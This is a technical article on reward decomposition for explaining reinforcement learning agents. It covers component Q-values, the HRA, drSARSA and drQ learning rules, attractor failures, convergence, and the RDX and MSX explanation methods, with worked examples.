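# Reward decomposition explanations for reinforcement learning agents

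## Why action values are split by kind of reward

Reward decomposition is a method for explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Such an agent usually estimates how much reward will follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. These estimates rank the actions but don't show why one ranks above another. Reward decomposition divides the reward into named parts, such as progress, fuel and crashes, learns a separate estimate for each part of each action's reward, and explains a choice by comparing these estimates across actions.

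### States, actions and values

A program that drives a car in a racing game receives a description of its situation many times a second. This description is the state, s, and it covers the car's position and speed, the bend ahead, and any obstacles nearby. The program picks an action, a (steer left, steer right, brake, or hold straight). The game then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the program receives a reward, R(s,a). The reward is a number that the designer has attached to events in the game, such as points for getting nearer the finish or a penalty for a crash. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. The states, actions, chances and rewards together form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

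An agent that considered only the next reward would do badly, so agents learn to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step until it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return.

The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

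Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t) ], starting from s_0 = s and a_0 = a.

Here E is the average over all random outcomes. The first action need not be the one the policy would have picked. This matters for explanation because it gives a value to actions the policy would not have chosen. For example, Q^π(s, hold straight) is the expected return if the car holds straight once and then follows its usual policy.

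An agent with good action values has an easy job, since it only has to take the action with the highest value in each state. That is the greedy policy. To get the values, the standard Q-learning algorithm starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is a small learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which is the received reward plus the value of the best next action. When a problem has too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead. The best-known version is the Deep Q-Network (DQN).

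Suppose a car's action values are 5 for swerving and 3 for holding straight, so it makes the greedy choice and swerves. It may have swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid hitting something. The two values don't show which, so an engineer can't tell from them whether the car takes obstacles into account. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) opens with this case.

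### A reward with several parts

The remedy starts from the reward. Let C be a set of reward components, say progress, crash and fuel. At each step the environment now hands over a list of numbers, one per component, in place of a single number. This is the vector-valued reward, and its parts add up to the old one:

R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a).

The agent's goal stays the same. It still tries to maximize the total.

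Most designers already split reward by kind when they write a reward function. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, point out that anyone who writes a reward function has to think through the distinct circumstances in which the agent earns or loses reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of the video game Dota 2, where the reward function sums more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths. In ordinary training, the program adds these up first, so the agent receives only the total.

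The component value Q_c^π(s,a) is the action value counted in component c only: the expected discounted sum of future crash penalties, for instance, and nothing else. Substituting the split reward into the definition of the action value gives

Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_c R_c(s_t,a_t) ]

= Σ_c E[ Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t,a_t) ] = Σ_c Q_c^π(s,a).

The second line follows from the first by linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The component values therefore add up exactly to the total action value.

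The derivation requires only that all components share one discount factor and add up to the reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) allows each component to be a non-linear function of the state, so a bonus given only for finishing with fuel left can be its own component. It also allows each component a weight, which carries through the derivation unchanged. The policy doesn't have to be good either. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the same argument for an agent that picks its actions at random.

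An invented example shows what the split adds. A barrel lies in the car's path. The car loses 10 points if it hits the barrel, but the race continues. It will hit the barrel half the time if it holds straight and one time in ten if it swerves. Assuming it hits nothing afterwards, the crash component of the action value is −5 for holding straight and −1 for swerving. Swerving also makes the route a little longer and burns more fuel. In a second state, there is no barrel, only a gap on the inside of the bend, and the risk of a crash is the same whichever way the car goes.

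| State and action | Progress | Crash | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel ahead: swerve | 8 | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| Barrel ahead: hold straight | 9 | −5 | −1 | 3 |
| Difference | −1 | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| Gap on the inside: swerve | 9 | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| Gap on the inside: hold straight | 6 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Difference | +3 | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The totals and the decision are the same in both states. In the first, the car gives up some progress and fuel to avoid a crash. In the second, it uses extra fuel to make more progress, and crashes don't affect the choice.

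### Why the policy has to be fixed

Every term in the derivation has the same superscript π because the crash, fuel and progress values all assume that the driver follows the same policy after the first action. If the policies differed, the values might not add up to the total action value.

Picture the car on an open stretch, with two ways to carry on. Driving flat out earns 10 in progress and costs 6 in fuel, for a total of 4. Coasting earns 4 and costs 1, for a total of 3. The best policy is to drive flat out, and its component values, 10 and −6, add up to 4 as they should. Now ask of each component separately how well it could do. The best possible progress is 10. The best possible fuel value is −1. Those add up to 9, and no way of driving earns 9, because the first number assumes a driver who floors the pedal and the second assumes one who barely touches it. In general the sum of separate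 optima can only equal or exceed the optimum of the sum:

max_π Σ_c Q_c^π(s,a) ≤ Σ_c max_π Q_c^π(s,a).

The standard form of the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) adds up values that are each optimal for one component of the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues, who proposed HRA, acknowledge that this sum differs from the true optimal value and that acting greedily on it generally does not give an optimal policy.

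The component values of the best policy for the total reward add up to its total values, as long as every component is evaluated under that policy. But a learning agent keeps changing its policy, and each change can shift all the component values. For example, if the designer doubles the crash penalty, the car may start to drive more slowly, which will change its fuel value even though the penalty for using fuel is the same.

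A component value predicts how much of that component's reward this particular driver will collect, which may be much less than a driver devoted to that component could collect. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) present an algorithm in which every component learns from the next action that is best for the total. They conclude that a single component's value doesn't represent the expected return from that component, or anything else on its own, and is meaningful only as part of the sum. This seems too strong for a policy that has stopped changing, because the definition above makes the component value exactly that expected return. Their conclusion better fits the estimates in the middle of training, when the policy is still changing.

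### From better learning to explanation

Reward decomposition had other uses before it was used to explain agents' behavior. *Strategy Masking* (2025), a paper on adjusting an agent's incentives by hiding some of its component values, sorts the earlier uses into hierarchical reinforcement learning, faster learning and explainability. The hierarchical work goes back at least to 1994, and much of it divides a task into subtasks that the agent completes one after another. Juozapaitis and colleagues treat this division over time as separate from their split by kind of reward, which applies at every moment of the task, and say the two can be combined.

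The additive scheme took shape in Russell and Zimdars (2003), *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built a complex agent out of simpler sub-agents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each sub-agent reports a Q-value for every possible action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest sum. Russell and Zimdars preferred this to designs in which sub-agents only recommend an action, which makes sense because a recommendation alone doesn't tell the arbitrator how strong the preference is. Their design also saves work, since in some cases a sub-agent can ignore much of the state and many of the actions.

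Earlier work had already found the problem with separate optima. The whole agent reaches an optimal policy if each sub-agent learns by Sarsa, which evaluates the actions actually taken, but not if each runs Q-learning on its own reward. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits that work with the term "illusion of control", which means that each sub-agent learns as though it alone will choose all future actions.

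Van Seijen and colleagues accepted that fault in HRA, saying that they were relaxing the demand for optimal behaviour to make learning more efficient. They reasoned that a full value function may depend on everything in the state, while the value of one component often depends on very little of it, and that a network can learn a simple function more easily than a complicated one. In their test problem, an agent collects five fruits scattered over ten possible places on a 10 × 10 grid. They made one component for each place, so each component had to track only the agent's position and whether its place held a fruit. With the same network, HRA clearly outperformed DQN, and on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man it scored above human level. They were not concerned with whether a person could interpret the components.

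A year later, Erwig and colleagues at Oregon State University set out to explain an agent's decisions. They were working on adaptive programs, in which a programmer who does not know how best to code a decision marks it as a choice point and leaves it to reinforcement learning. The programmer will then want to know why the program decides as it does, so Erwig and colleagues let the programmer label each reward with a type. Their example is another fruit-collecting agent, on a grid where lightning can strike and end the game. The single Q-values favour a move to the right, but the programmer cannot tell from them which fruit the agent is heading for or whether lightning threatens in the other directions. With nine reward types, one for lightning and one for each fruit, the programmer can see that the agent prefers moving right to moving down because it expects more reward from almost every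 fruit and a lower risk of a strike.

Erwig and colleagues recognized that they had reached a problem Russell and Zimdars had already formulated, with "sub-agents" in place of "reward types", and they adopted the 2003 learning algorithm.

Juozapaitis and colleagues, including Erwig and his co-author Alan Fern, developed the form of the method that most later work uses. They defined it for reinforcement learning agents in general, starting from a vector-valued reward. They argued that the existing ways of learning component values were unsuited to explanation, and proved that another one converges to the correct values in the table-based case. They paired this learning method with two ways of presenting the result, the reward difference explanation (RDX) and the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX).

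### The question it answers

Reward decomposition explains why an agent chose one action rather than another in a given state by comparing the rewards expected from each. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024, therefore classes it as an explanation by expected outcome. Explanations by feature importance, such as heat maps of the pixels that influenced a network, are a different kind. A heat map might show that the barrel mattered to the car's decision, while the component values show how much reward the car could expect to lose by hitting it. The survey counts ten works that explain single actions through expected reward, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

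The agent learns component values from component rewards, so someone normally has to expose those rewards before training begins. If a network has only ever produced totals, there is no way to recover components of 8, −1 and −2 from its total of 5. Exposing the rewards often takes little work. For their experiments, Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the interface of OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments, with a side channel for the separate rewards, which ordinary agents can ignore. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the Gym environments they used already computed their rewards as sums, so they passed the terms to the learning algorithm without changing the environments or the totals.

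In principle, the reward can also be split after training. Additivity holds for any fixed policy, including a trained agent's, so one can split the reward, run the agent and estimate how much of each kind it collects. This requires the original reward code and an environment to run the agent in. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses large language models to explain trained agents, automates the splitting. It prompts a language model with the Python reward function used in training and a short description of the controlled system. The model must then write a new function that returns each component separately, and give each component a concise name.

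## Learning one action value for each kind of reward

An agent's policy changes during training, so an algorithm that learns component values must specify which future behaviour those values assume. HRA, drSARSA and drQ each specify a different behaviour through one term in an otherwise identical update.

### One update, three choices of next action

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c in each component c, and arrives in state s′. All three algorithms then correct every component value in the same way:

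Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α ( r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′) ).

The second bracket holds the target, which the estimate moves towards. It depends on the action a′ that the agent will take in s′, and the algorithm has to fill that in. Juozapaitis and colleagues write the three algorithms as a single piece of pseudocode in which only a′ varies:

- HRA uses the action that is best for component c alone, argmax_a′ Q_c(s′,a′).
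- drSARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes next, even if that action is a random one.
- drQ uses the action that is best for the total, argmax_a′ Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′).

The car on the open stretch shows how far apart the targets can be. Driving flat out was the best choice there, with 10 in progress and −6 in fuel for a total of 4, while coasting was worth 4 and −1. Add a third action, braking, worth 1 and −2. The car has just gained 1 point for progress and lost 1 for fuel on its way to this state, and it happens to be exploring, so it brakes. With γ = 0.9, the targets are:

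| Algorithm | Next action for progress | Next action for fuel | Progress target | Fuel target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | flat out | coast | 10 | −1.9 | 8.1 |
| drSARSA | brake | brake | 1.9 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| drQ | flat out | flat out | 10 | −6.4 | 3.6 |

Ordinary Q-learning on the undivided reward would use the target 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and only drQ matches it. Over many updates, HRA learns how much progress a driver would make if it cared only about progress, and how much fuel a different driver would use if it cared only about saving fuel. drSARSA learns the values of the driver in training, including the effects of its random braking. drQ learns the values of a single driver that always takes the best action for the total reward.

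### How HRA can wait forever

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, use a small problem to show what happens when an agent acts on HRA's summed action values, each of which assumes that a different policy will choose the later actions. The agent can wait, go to goal 1 or go to goal 2, and reaching either goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1, waiting earns nothing, and γ = 0.9.

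The first component counts only the reward for goal 1. Going to goal 1 has a value of 1. Waiting has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it delays the reward by one step and HRA computes each component's value as if the next action will be the best one for that component. The second component also gives waiting a value of 0.9, as if the agent will go to goal 2 next. HRA adds the two values, so waiting scores 1.8. Going to goal 1 scores 1 in the first component and 0 in the second, because the episode then ends, so its total is 1. The agent therefore waits, which leaves it in the same state with the same values, so it keeps waiting and never collects either reward.

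The 1.8 includes the reward for both goals, although the agent can reach only one of them. drQ avoids this by using the same next action for both components. If that action is to go to goal 1, waiting is worth 0.9 in the first component and 0 in the second. The total of 0.9 is less than the 1 for going to goal 1 immediately, so the agent goes. drQ would recover even if it started from HRA's values. As long as waiting has the highest total, its target is 0.9 times its current value, so the estimate falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then to 1.46, and drops below 1 after six full updates.

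Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. For goals worth r₁ and r₂, HRA waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both r₁ and r₂. If the rewards are equal, it waits at any discount factor γ above 0.5. They compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water, but point out that the cause is different. HRA can wait even when one goal is better (with rewards of 1 and 2, waiting scores 2.7 and taking the larger reward scores 2), and adding randomness to its choices doesn't help. The loss has no upper limit, since HRA would still collect nothing if each goal were worth 1,000. This fits the warning from Juozapaitis and colleagues that HRA's policy can be arbitrarily poor even after infinite training.

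Navigation problems tend to contain attractors, because a step towards one object is often a step away from another. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent stands against a wall with a fruit in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. Walking into the wall leaves all three distances unchanged, so each component's value for that action still includes the reward for reaching its own fruit soon afterwards. With γ = 0.9, HRA values walking into the wall at 3γ² = 2.43 and moving towards any fruit at γ + 2γ³ ≈ 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

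Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors cannot arise in a task if, for every component, no action is worse than losing a turn. They suggest resource scheduling as an example, with one component for each job's progress. A low enough discount factor γ also prevents attractors in a deterministic task where the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. It must be at most 1/(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions, which is 1/3 for an agent with four actions. But with a discount factor that low, the agent gives little weight to rewards even a few steps away.

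Laroche and colleagues tested this trade-off on Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man game in an 11 × 11 maze. Each of 75 positions has an even chance of holding a fruit worth 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of −10. With HRA's update and γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It played almost optimally with the same update at γ = 0.4, and with drQ's update at γ = 0.9. When they added random noise to the rewards, the low discount factor became a handicap, and drQ's update did better than HRA's even when drQ's noise had 100 times the variance. A fruit five steps away is worth only about 0.01 at γ = 0.4, which even slight noise can hide, compared with about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

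### HRA's record at Ms. Pac-Man

van Seijen and colleagues got their best results with HRA by replacing the single next action with an average over all of them:

target = r_c + γ × (1/|A|) Σ_a′ Q_c(s′,a′).

These are the component values of an agent that will choose every later action at random. Because they all describe the same policy, they create no attractors. The real agent instead takes the action with the highest sum. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised to find that this works well in many navigation tasks. This is probably because even an agent moving at random is more likely to reach a fruit soon if it starts nearby, so the values still tend to be higher for actions that lead toward fruit.

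In their fruit-collecting test, the network had 110 inputs for the agent's position and the fruits, 250 hidden units, and ten groups of four outputs, with one group for each fruit position and one output for each move. DQN learned best with the usual optimal action values, while HRA learned best with the values of a random policy. HRA's lead over DQN grew when each group of outputs received only the inputs for the agent's position and its own fruit. The same restricted network made DQN perform worse. This supports their argument for simpler value functions, since HRA benefited from leaving out information that a component didn't need.

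For Ms. Pac-Man, they used close to 1,800 value functions, each for reaching one location on one of the game's maps. These too evaluate a random policy. The program values an object by multiplying the value function for its location by the object's worth, for instance 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. HRA scored 25,304 points from the game's fixed start and 23,770 from random points in recorded human games. The human scores were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier learning programs had reached 6,673 and 2,251.

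Those scores are far above all earlier ones, but they are weak evidence about HRA's standard update, because the winning program didn't use it. The program also didn't simply add up its component values. An earlier version did, and it had trouble finishing levels because the negative values for ghosts outweighed everything else once only a few pellets were left. The final version rescaled the values of the point-scoring objects and added two kinds of exploration bonus. Laroche and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pac-Boy, where an agent with random-policy values rarely ate all the fruit. A player who moves at random near a ghost will probably run into it, so these values overstate the danger to a player who can steer away. They would also be misleading as an explanation, since they predict the points and deaths of a Ms. Pac-Man who moves at random.

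### Learning from an agent that explores

drSARSA is the algorithm of Russell and Zimdars with reward components in place of sub-agents. Every component learns from the action that really came next, so the values all describe one policy, and each converges to the correct component value of that policy. The difficulty for explanation is that this is the training policy.

During training, agents commonly use ε-greedy exploration: they take a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Engineers usually switch exploration off after training, but drSARSA's values still include the consequences of the random actions. Suppose a robot has to walk ten steps along the edge of a cliff, one of its four possible moves takes it over the edge, and it loses 10 points if it falls. With ε = 0.1, it has a 2.5% chance of falling by accident at each step and a 22% chance over the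 whole path. Ignoring discounting, its cliff component is about −2.2. Once exploration is off, the robot never falls, so the correct value is 0.

Exploring less would reduce this error, but Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that this isn't a workable solution. An explanation compares the chosen action with the ones the agent rejected, and the agent must try those often enough to learn accurate values for them.

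A related rule, Expected Sarsa, averages the next value over all the actions the policy might take, weighted by their probabilities. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to learn a separate value for each reward component, and computes the probabilities from the total value so that all the component values describe the same policy. Averaging removes the randomness of sampling the next action. With ε-greedy exploration, however, the learned values still describe an agent that sometimes acts at random.

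### Learning from the best action for the total

drQ lets the agent explore while it learns the values of the greedy policy. The rule comes from work on teams. Kok and Vlassis (2004), in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, wanted several agents to learn to act together, such as two predators that have to corner a prey on a grid. Each agent i has its own reward R_i and its own share Q_i of the team's value. After every step, the agents work out the joint action a* that would be best for the team in the next state, and each agent moves its share towards R_i + γ Q_i(s′,a*). Juozapaitis and colleagues put reward components in place of the agents. Laroche and colleagues had already used the rule for a single agent with a divided reward, under the name "empathic planning".

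Adding up the component targets shows how drQ relates to ordinary Q-learning. If a⁺ is the action with the highest total in s′, then

Σ_c ( r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) ) = r + γ Σ_c Q_c(s′,a⁺) = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′).

The right-hand side is the Q-learning target, so when the agent keeps its values in a table, the sum of drQ's component values changes exactly as a single Q-learning value would. The agent then learns the same policy at the same speed, and keeping the components separate takes only some extra memory and computing time.

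drQ does give up part of what made HRA fast. A driver who cares only about fuel would drive the same way whether or not the next bend offers a chance to overtake, so HRA's fuel component could ignore other cars. Under drQ, the fuel component has to predict how much fuel the car will burn while it pursues the total reward, which includes overtaking. Anything that affects the car's decisions can affect its fuel use. Laroche and colleagues accordingly prove that the rule leads to an optimal policy when every component has access to the full state. Their Pac-Boy components saw only the player's position and one fruit, and so had to guess the best action for the total. The proof doesn't cover that case, although learning converged in all of their experiments.

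The proof by Laroche and colleagues concerns the sum of the components, as does a later proof by Fatemi and Tavakoli for a wider class of algorithms that also transform the values. An explanation also needs each component to be correct, since errors of +3 in progress and −3 in fuel would cancel in the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues give a theorem that covers each component separately. Under the standard conditions for Q-learning, it guarantees that Q_c(s,a) converges with probability 1 to Q_c^π\*(s,a), the component value of the optimal policy π\*, for every component, state and action.

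The convergence guarantee assumes a table with finitely many states and actions, an agent that never stops updating any state-action pair, and learning rates for each pair that satisfy Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞. The infinite first sum lets the estimates move far enough to correct a bad start, and the finite second sum lets the random noise in individual rewards eventually average out. A learning rate of 1/n at the nth visit to a pair meets both learning-rate conditions, but a constant rate, which is common in practice, doesn't meet the second.

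Standard proofs that Q-learning converges rely on a contraction, an update that brings any two sets of estimates closer together. At first, drQ's component updates don't appear to have this property. If driving flat out and coasting have almost equal totals, a tiny change in one estimate can switch the greedy action. The next-state fuel value in the target then jumps from −6 to −1, so the update can move two nearly identical sets of estimates far apart.

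Juozapaitis and colleagues show that a contraction appears after a finite number of updates. Their workshop paper only outlines the argument and leaves the full proof to a longer version, but the step is easy to fill in when every state has a single best action. The total converges because it follows Q-learning. In each state, there is a gap between the true total of the best action and that of the runner-up. Once every estimated total is within half the smallest such gap of its true value, the greedy action is the best action in every state and stops changing. From then on, drQ only estimates how much of each component's reward a fixed policy collects. Errors in the next state's value are multiplied by γ when they enter the target, so they shrink over time, and the update leaves only the correct values unchanged.

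### When two actions tie

If two actions are equally good, the greedy action may never stop switching between them. The total action value still converges, since it is the same for either action, but the values for each kind of reward may not, because two optimal policies can earn the same total from different mixes of rewards.

The agent with two goals is in this position. An optimal agent could always choose goal 1, always choose goal 2, or toss a coin. Its total is 1 in every case, and waiting for one step is always worth 0.9. But the component values of waiting depend on where the agent would go afterwards. Subtracting them from the values of going to goal 1 now, which are 1 and 0, gives three different accounts of why going to goal 1 is better than waiting:

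| Where the agent would go after waiting | Difference in goal 1 reward | Difference in goal 2 reward | Difference in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Goal 2 | +1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Either, by coin toss | +0.55 | −0.45 | +0.1 |

In the top row, the agent gains a little by collecting the same reward sooner. In the middle row, it gives up one goal for the other. Each explanation is correct for the policy it describes, and neither policy is better in terms of total reward.

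In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) studied how ties between actions affect agents that learn a separate value for each objective. In one of their problems, an action leads to a state with two further choices, which give rewards of (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) in three objectives. Both choices total 1. An agent that picks between them at random learns a value of (7, −3, −3) for the earlier action, which also totals 1. Vamplew and colleagues observe that this doesn't harm an agent with a linear score, such as a plain sum, because every mixture of the tied choices has the same score. Ties therefore don't harm a drQ agent's behaviour, but they do affect the explanation, which would predict a loss of 3 in each of two components when every actual run loses 1 in one and 5 in the other.

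One precaution is to break ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first action on the list. Vamplew and colleagues tried this with a non-linear score, where mixed values can mislead the agent into a worse policy. Compared with random tie-breaking, it prevented the wrong final policy in 1,493 trials, almost 30% of the total. But a fixed rule settles only exact ties. While the estimates are still changing, the ranking of two actions with nearly equal value can keep reversing, and Vamplew and colleagues cite evidence that the greedy action changes extremely often in DQN and similar systems. Each change can alter the component values greatly while barely affecting the total. The component values may therefore still be unsettled after the agent's score has levelled off.

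### The neural-network version

For problems too large for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted DQN into drDQN. Each reward component has a network with weights θ_c that takes the state as input and outputs that component's value for each action. The networks can be separate or share their first layers. Sharing lets all the components use the same learned features of the state, but training one component can then change the estimates for the others.

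As in DQN, the agent stores its experiences in a memory and learns from small random batches of them. Each stored item i consists of a state s_i, an action a_i, the list of component rewards, and the next state s′_i. For a batch, drDQN adjusts the weights of each component to reduce the squared error

L(θ_c) = Σ_i ( y_c,i − Q_c(s_i, a_i; θ_c) )²,

where the target is

y_c,i = r_c,i + γ Q_c(s′_i, a_i⁺; θ′_c),

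or simply r_c,i if the episode ended at s′_i. The next action is the one that is best for the total:

a_i⁺ = argmax_a′ Σ_c Q_c(s′_i, a′; θ′_c).

The weights θ′_c belong to the target network, an older copy of the component networks that the program refreshes with the current weights from time to time. Without this copy, every weight update would also change the training targets. The target network selects a_i⁺ and supplies that action's value in each component, so all the components learn from the same action.

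Changing a_i⁺ turns drDQN into a neural-network version of HRA or drSARSA. In the HRA version, each component selects its own best action. In the drSARSA version, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call drDSARSA, the program draws a new ε-greedy action in s′_i. In their experience, this worked at least as well as updating only along the agent's current path.

The convergence theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, which adjust many values at once and can only approximate the right ones. Even so, drQ has become a standard example of reward decomposition. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for communications engineers, still uses it to introduce the idea.

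### A check against exact values

For most interesting problems, nobody can calculate the true component values to check the learned ones against. Juozapaitis and colleagues built a small grid called Cliffworld where they could calculate these values. An agent moves one cell at a time in four directions, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. Reaching a cliff loses the agent 10 points, a gold bar gains it 10, and the two treasures are worth 1 and 15. The monster's penalty is 2 in one of the paper's captions and 20 in its text. Cliffs, monsters and treasures end the episode, so the best route avoids the monster with either penalty. It runs around and along a row of cliffs to the larger treasure.

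The four reward components are cliff, gold, monster and treasure. Each has a linear network whose input only marks which cell the agent is in, so the network has a separate weight for every cell and action, much like a table. The discount factor was 0.99, and ε fell from 0.9 to 0.1 during training and then stayed there. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained each algorithm five times and tested it on ten games at each stage. At each stage they also calculated the exact component values of the agent's current greedy policy from the known rules of the grid, and measured how far the learned values were from these on average.

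drDQN and drDSARSA both found the optimal policy, and their component values ended up almost exactly right. HRA didn't find it, and its values stayed far from those of its own policy. HRA does choose its actions by these numbers, but they don't predict the rewards it goes on to collect.

HRA's failure was clearest in cell (3,4), directly below a treasure. The correct move is up, but HRA moved right, into the wall, and stayed there until the episode ran out. Its treasure values were close to those of the other algorithms, but it also assigned gold value to every action except moving up, which ends the episode and rules out the gold. After bumping into the wall, the agent could still fetch the gold among the cliffs, and the gold component's value reflected this. The treasure component's value likewise reflected that the agent could still take the treasure.

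This is the attractor again, and a little gold is enough to produce it. Delaying the treasure, worth 15, by one step reduces the treasure component to 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. HRA will then rate the wall above the treasure if the wall's gold component is worth more than 0.15, and a 10-point bar that is 100 steps away is still worth about 3.7. The total values alone would have shown that HRA rated the wall above the treasure, but the component values were needed to trace the error to the gold.

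The good result for drDSARSA is harder to reconcile with the argument against it. Its values should have included accidental falls, since ε never went below 0.1, yet they closely matched the values of a policy that doesn't explore. One possible reason is that the error measure averages over all cells, actions and components, so a bias in the few cells beside a cliff might have little effect on it. The experiment gives strong evidence against HRA's standard update as a basis for explanation, but the case for drQ over drSARSA rests mainly on the theory.

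## Explaining why one action is preferred to another

A trained agent has a learned value for each reward component of each action. The fruit-collecting agent of Erwig and colleagues has four moves and nine reward types, so it has 36 values in each state. The reward difference explanation (RDX) and the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) use these values to compare two actions. The RDX lists the difference in every component, and the MSX keeps only enough of these differences to account for the choice.

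### Subtracting one action from the other

Comparing two actions fits the way people ask for reasons. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) draws on a survey of over 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Perhaps the survey's most important finding was that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a car swerved probably expected something else, such as driving straight, and wants to know why it swerved instead. A contrastive question is also easier to answer, because the answer can leave out everything the two cases have in common.

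For actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, the RDX has one difference for each component c:

Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂).

A positive difference is an advantage of a₁ and a negative one is a disadvantage. The differences add up to the difference in total action value, which is positive whenever the agent prefers a₁. Juozapaitis and colleagues draw the RDX as a bar chart with one bar per component. When the car swerves around the barrel, the chart has a crash bar at +4 and two bars at −1, for progress and fuel. The lower risk of a crash outweighs the disadvantages in progress and fuel.

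A short bar means only that the two actions differ little in that component. In the state with a gap on the inside of the bend, the crash bar is zero, but the car's expected loss from crashes is 2 points whichever way it goes. To find out how dangerous the situation is, an engineer has to look at each action's component values, which the interface built by Juozapaitis and colleagues displays along with the RDX.

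The bars also depend on which rejected action the user asks about. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning agents, calls the rejected alternative the "foil", a term from philosophy, and notes that the same fact has different explanations for different foils. If the car could also brake, the RDX comparing swerving with braking might show a large advantage in progress and none in crashes. Someone who saw only that chart wouldn't learn that the barrel influenced the choice to swerve.

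In an RDX, the agent takes the alternative action for a single step and then returns to its usual policy. For an agent that acts many times a second, this may be a much smaller change than the user has in mind. *TalkToAgent* therefore lets users hold the alternative action for a chosen period. Its test problem is four connected water tanks, where an operator can ask what would happen if the pumps ran at a different voltage for a while.

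### Keeping the reasons that settle the choice

An RDX with many components can overwhelm its reader, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define the MSX as a shorter version. Suppose a car can overtake a slower one or stay behind it, and overtaking has these differences: progress +6, race position +4, tyre wear +1, crash −7 and fuel −0.5. The MSX takes four steps:

1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages. This gives the total disadvantage, d = 7 + 0.5 = 7.5.
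2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. Progress alone gives 6, which is too little, but progress and position give 10. These two form the positive half, MSX⁺.
3. Subtract the smallest member of MSX⁺ from its sum. This gives the just-insufficient advantage, v = 10 − 4 = 6.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages whose sizes add up to more than v. The crash difference is enough, since 7 is greater than 6. It forms the negative half, MSX⁻.

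The explanation now has three reasons in place of five. Overtaking gains progress and position, and these outweigh the higher risk of a crash. In symbols, with C as the set of components,

d = Σ_c |Δ_c|, over the components with Δ_c < 0,

MSX⁺ = the smallest M ⊆ C such that Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d,

v = Σ_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c,

MSX⁻ = the smallest M ⊆ C such that Σ_{c∈M} −Δ_c > v.

In the second step, a program can add advantages from the largest down and stop as soon as the sum exceeds d, without trying every possible set. No other pair of advantages has a larger sum than the two largest, so if their sum doesn't exceed d, no other pair's will. The same procedure works for the disadvantages in the last step.

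The negative half shows why the explanation needs every advantage in the positive half. Without position, overtaking has only its advantage of 6 in progress, which is less than the 7 it loses in crashes. Without progress, it has only its advantage of 4 in position. The number v is the largest total that can remain after removing one advantage from MSX⁺, so disadvantages that add up to more than v outweigh the remaining advantages, whichever one is removed.

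The three bars give a difference of 10 − 7 = 3, while the true difference in value, given by the full RDX, is 3.5. MSX⁺ is by definition greater than all the disadvantages combined, so the omitted disadvantages must total less than 3, and any omitted advantages only strengthen the case for overtaking. A reader who knows this definition can therefore rely on the shorter chart to tell which action is preferred.

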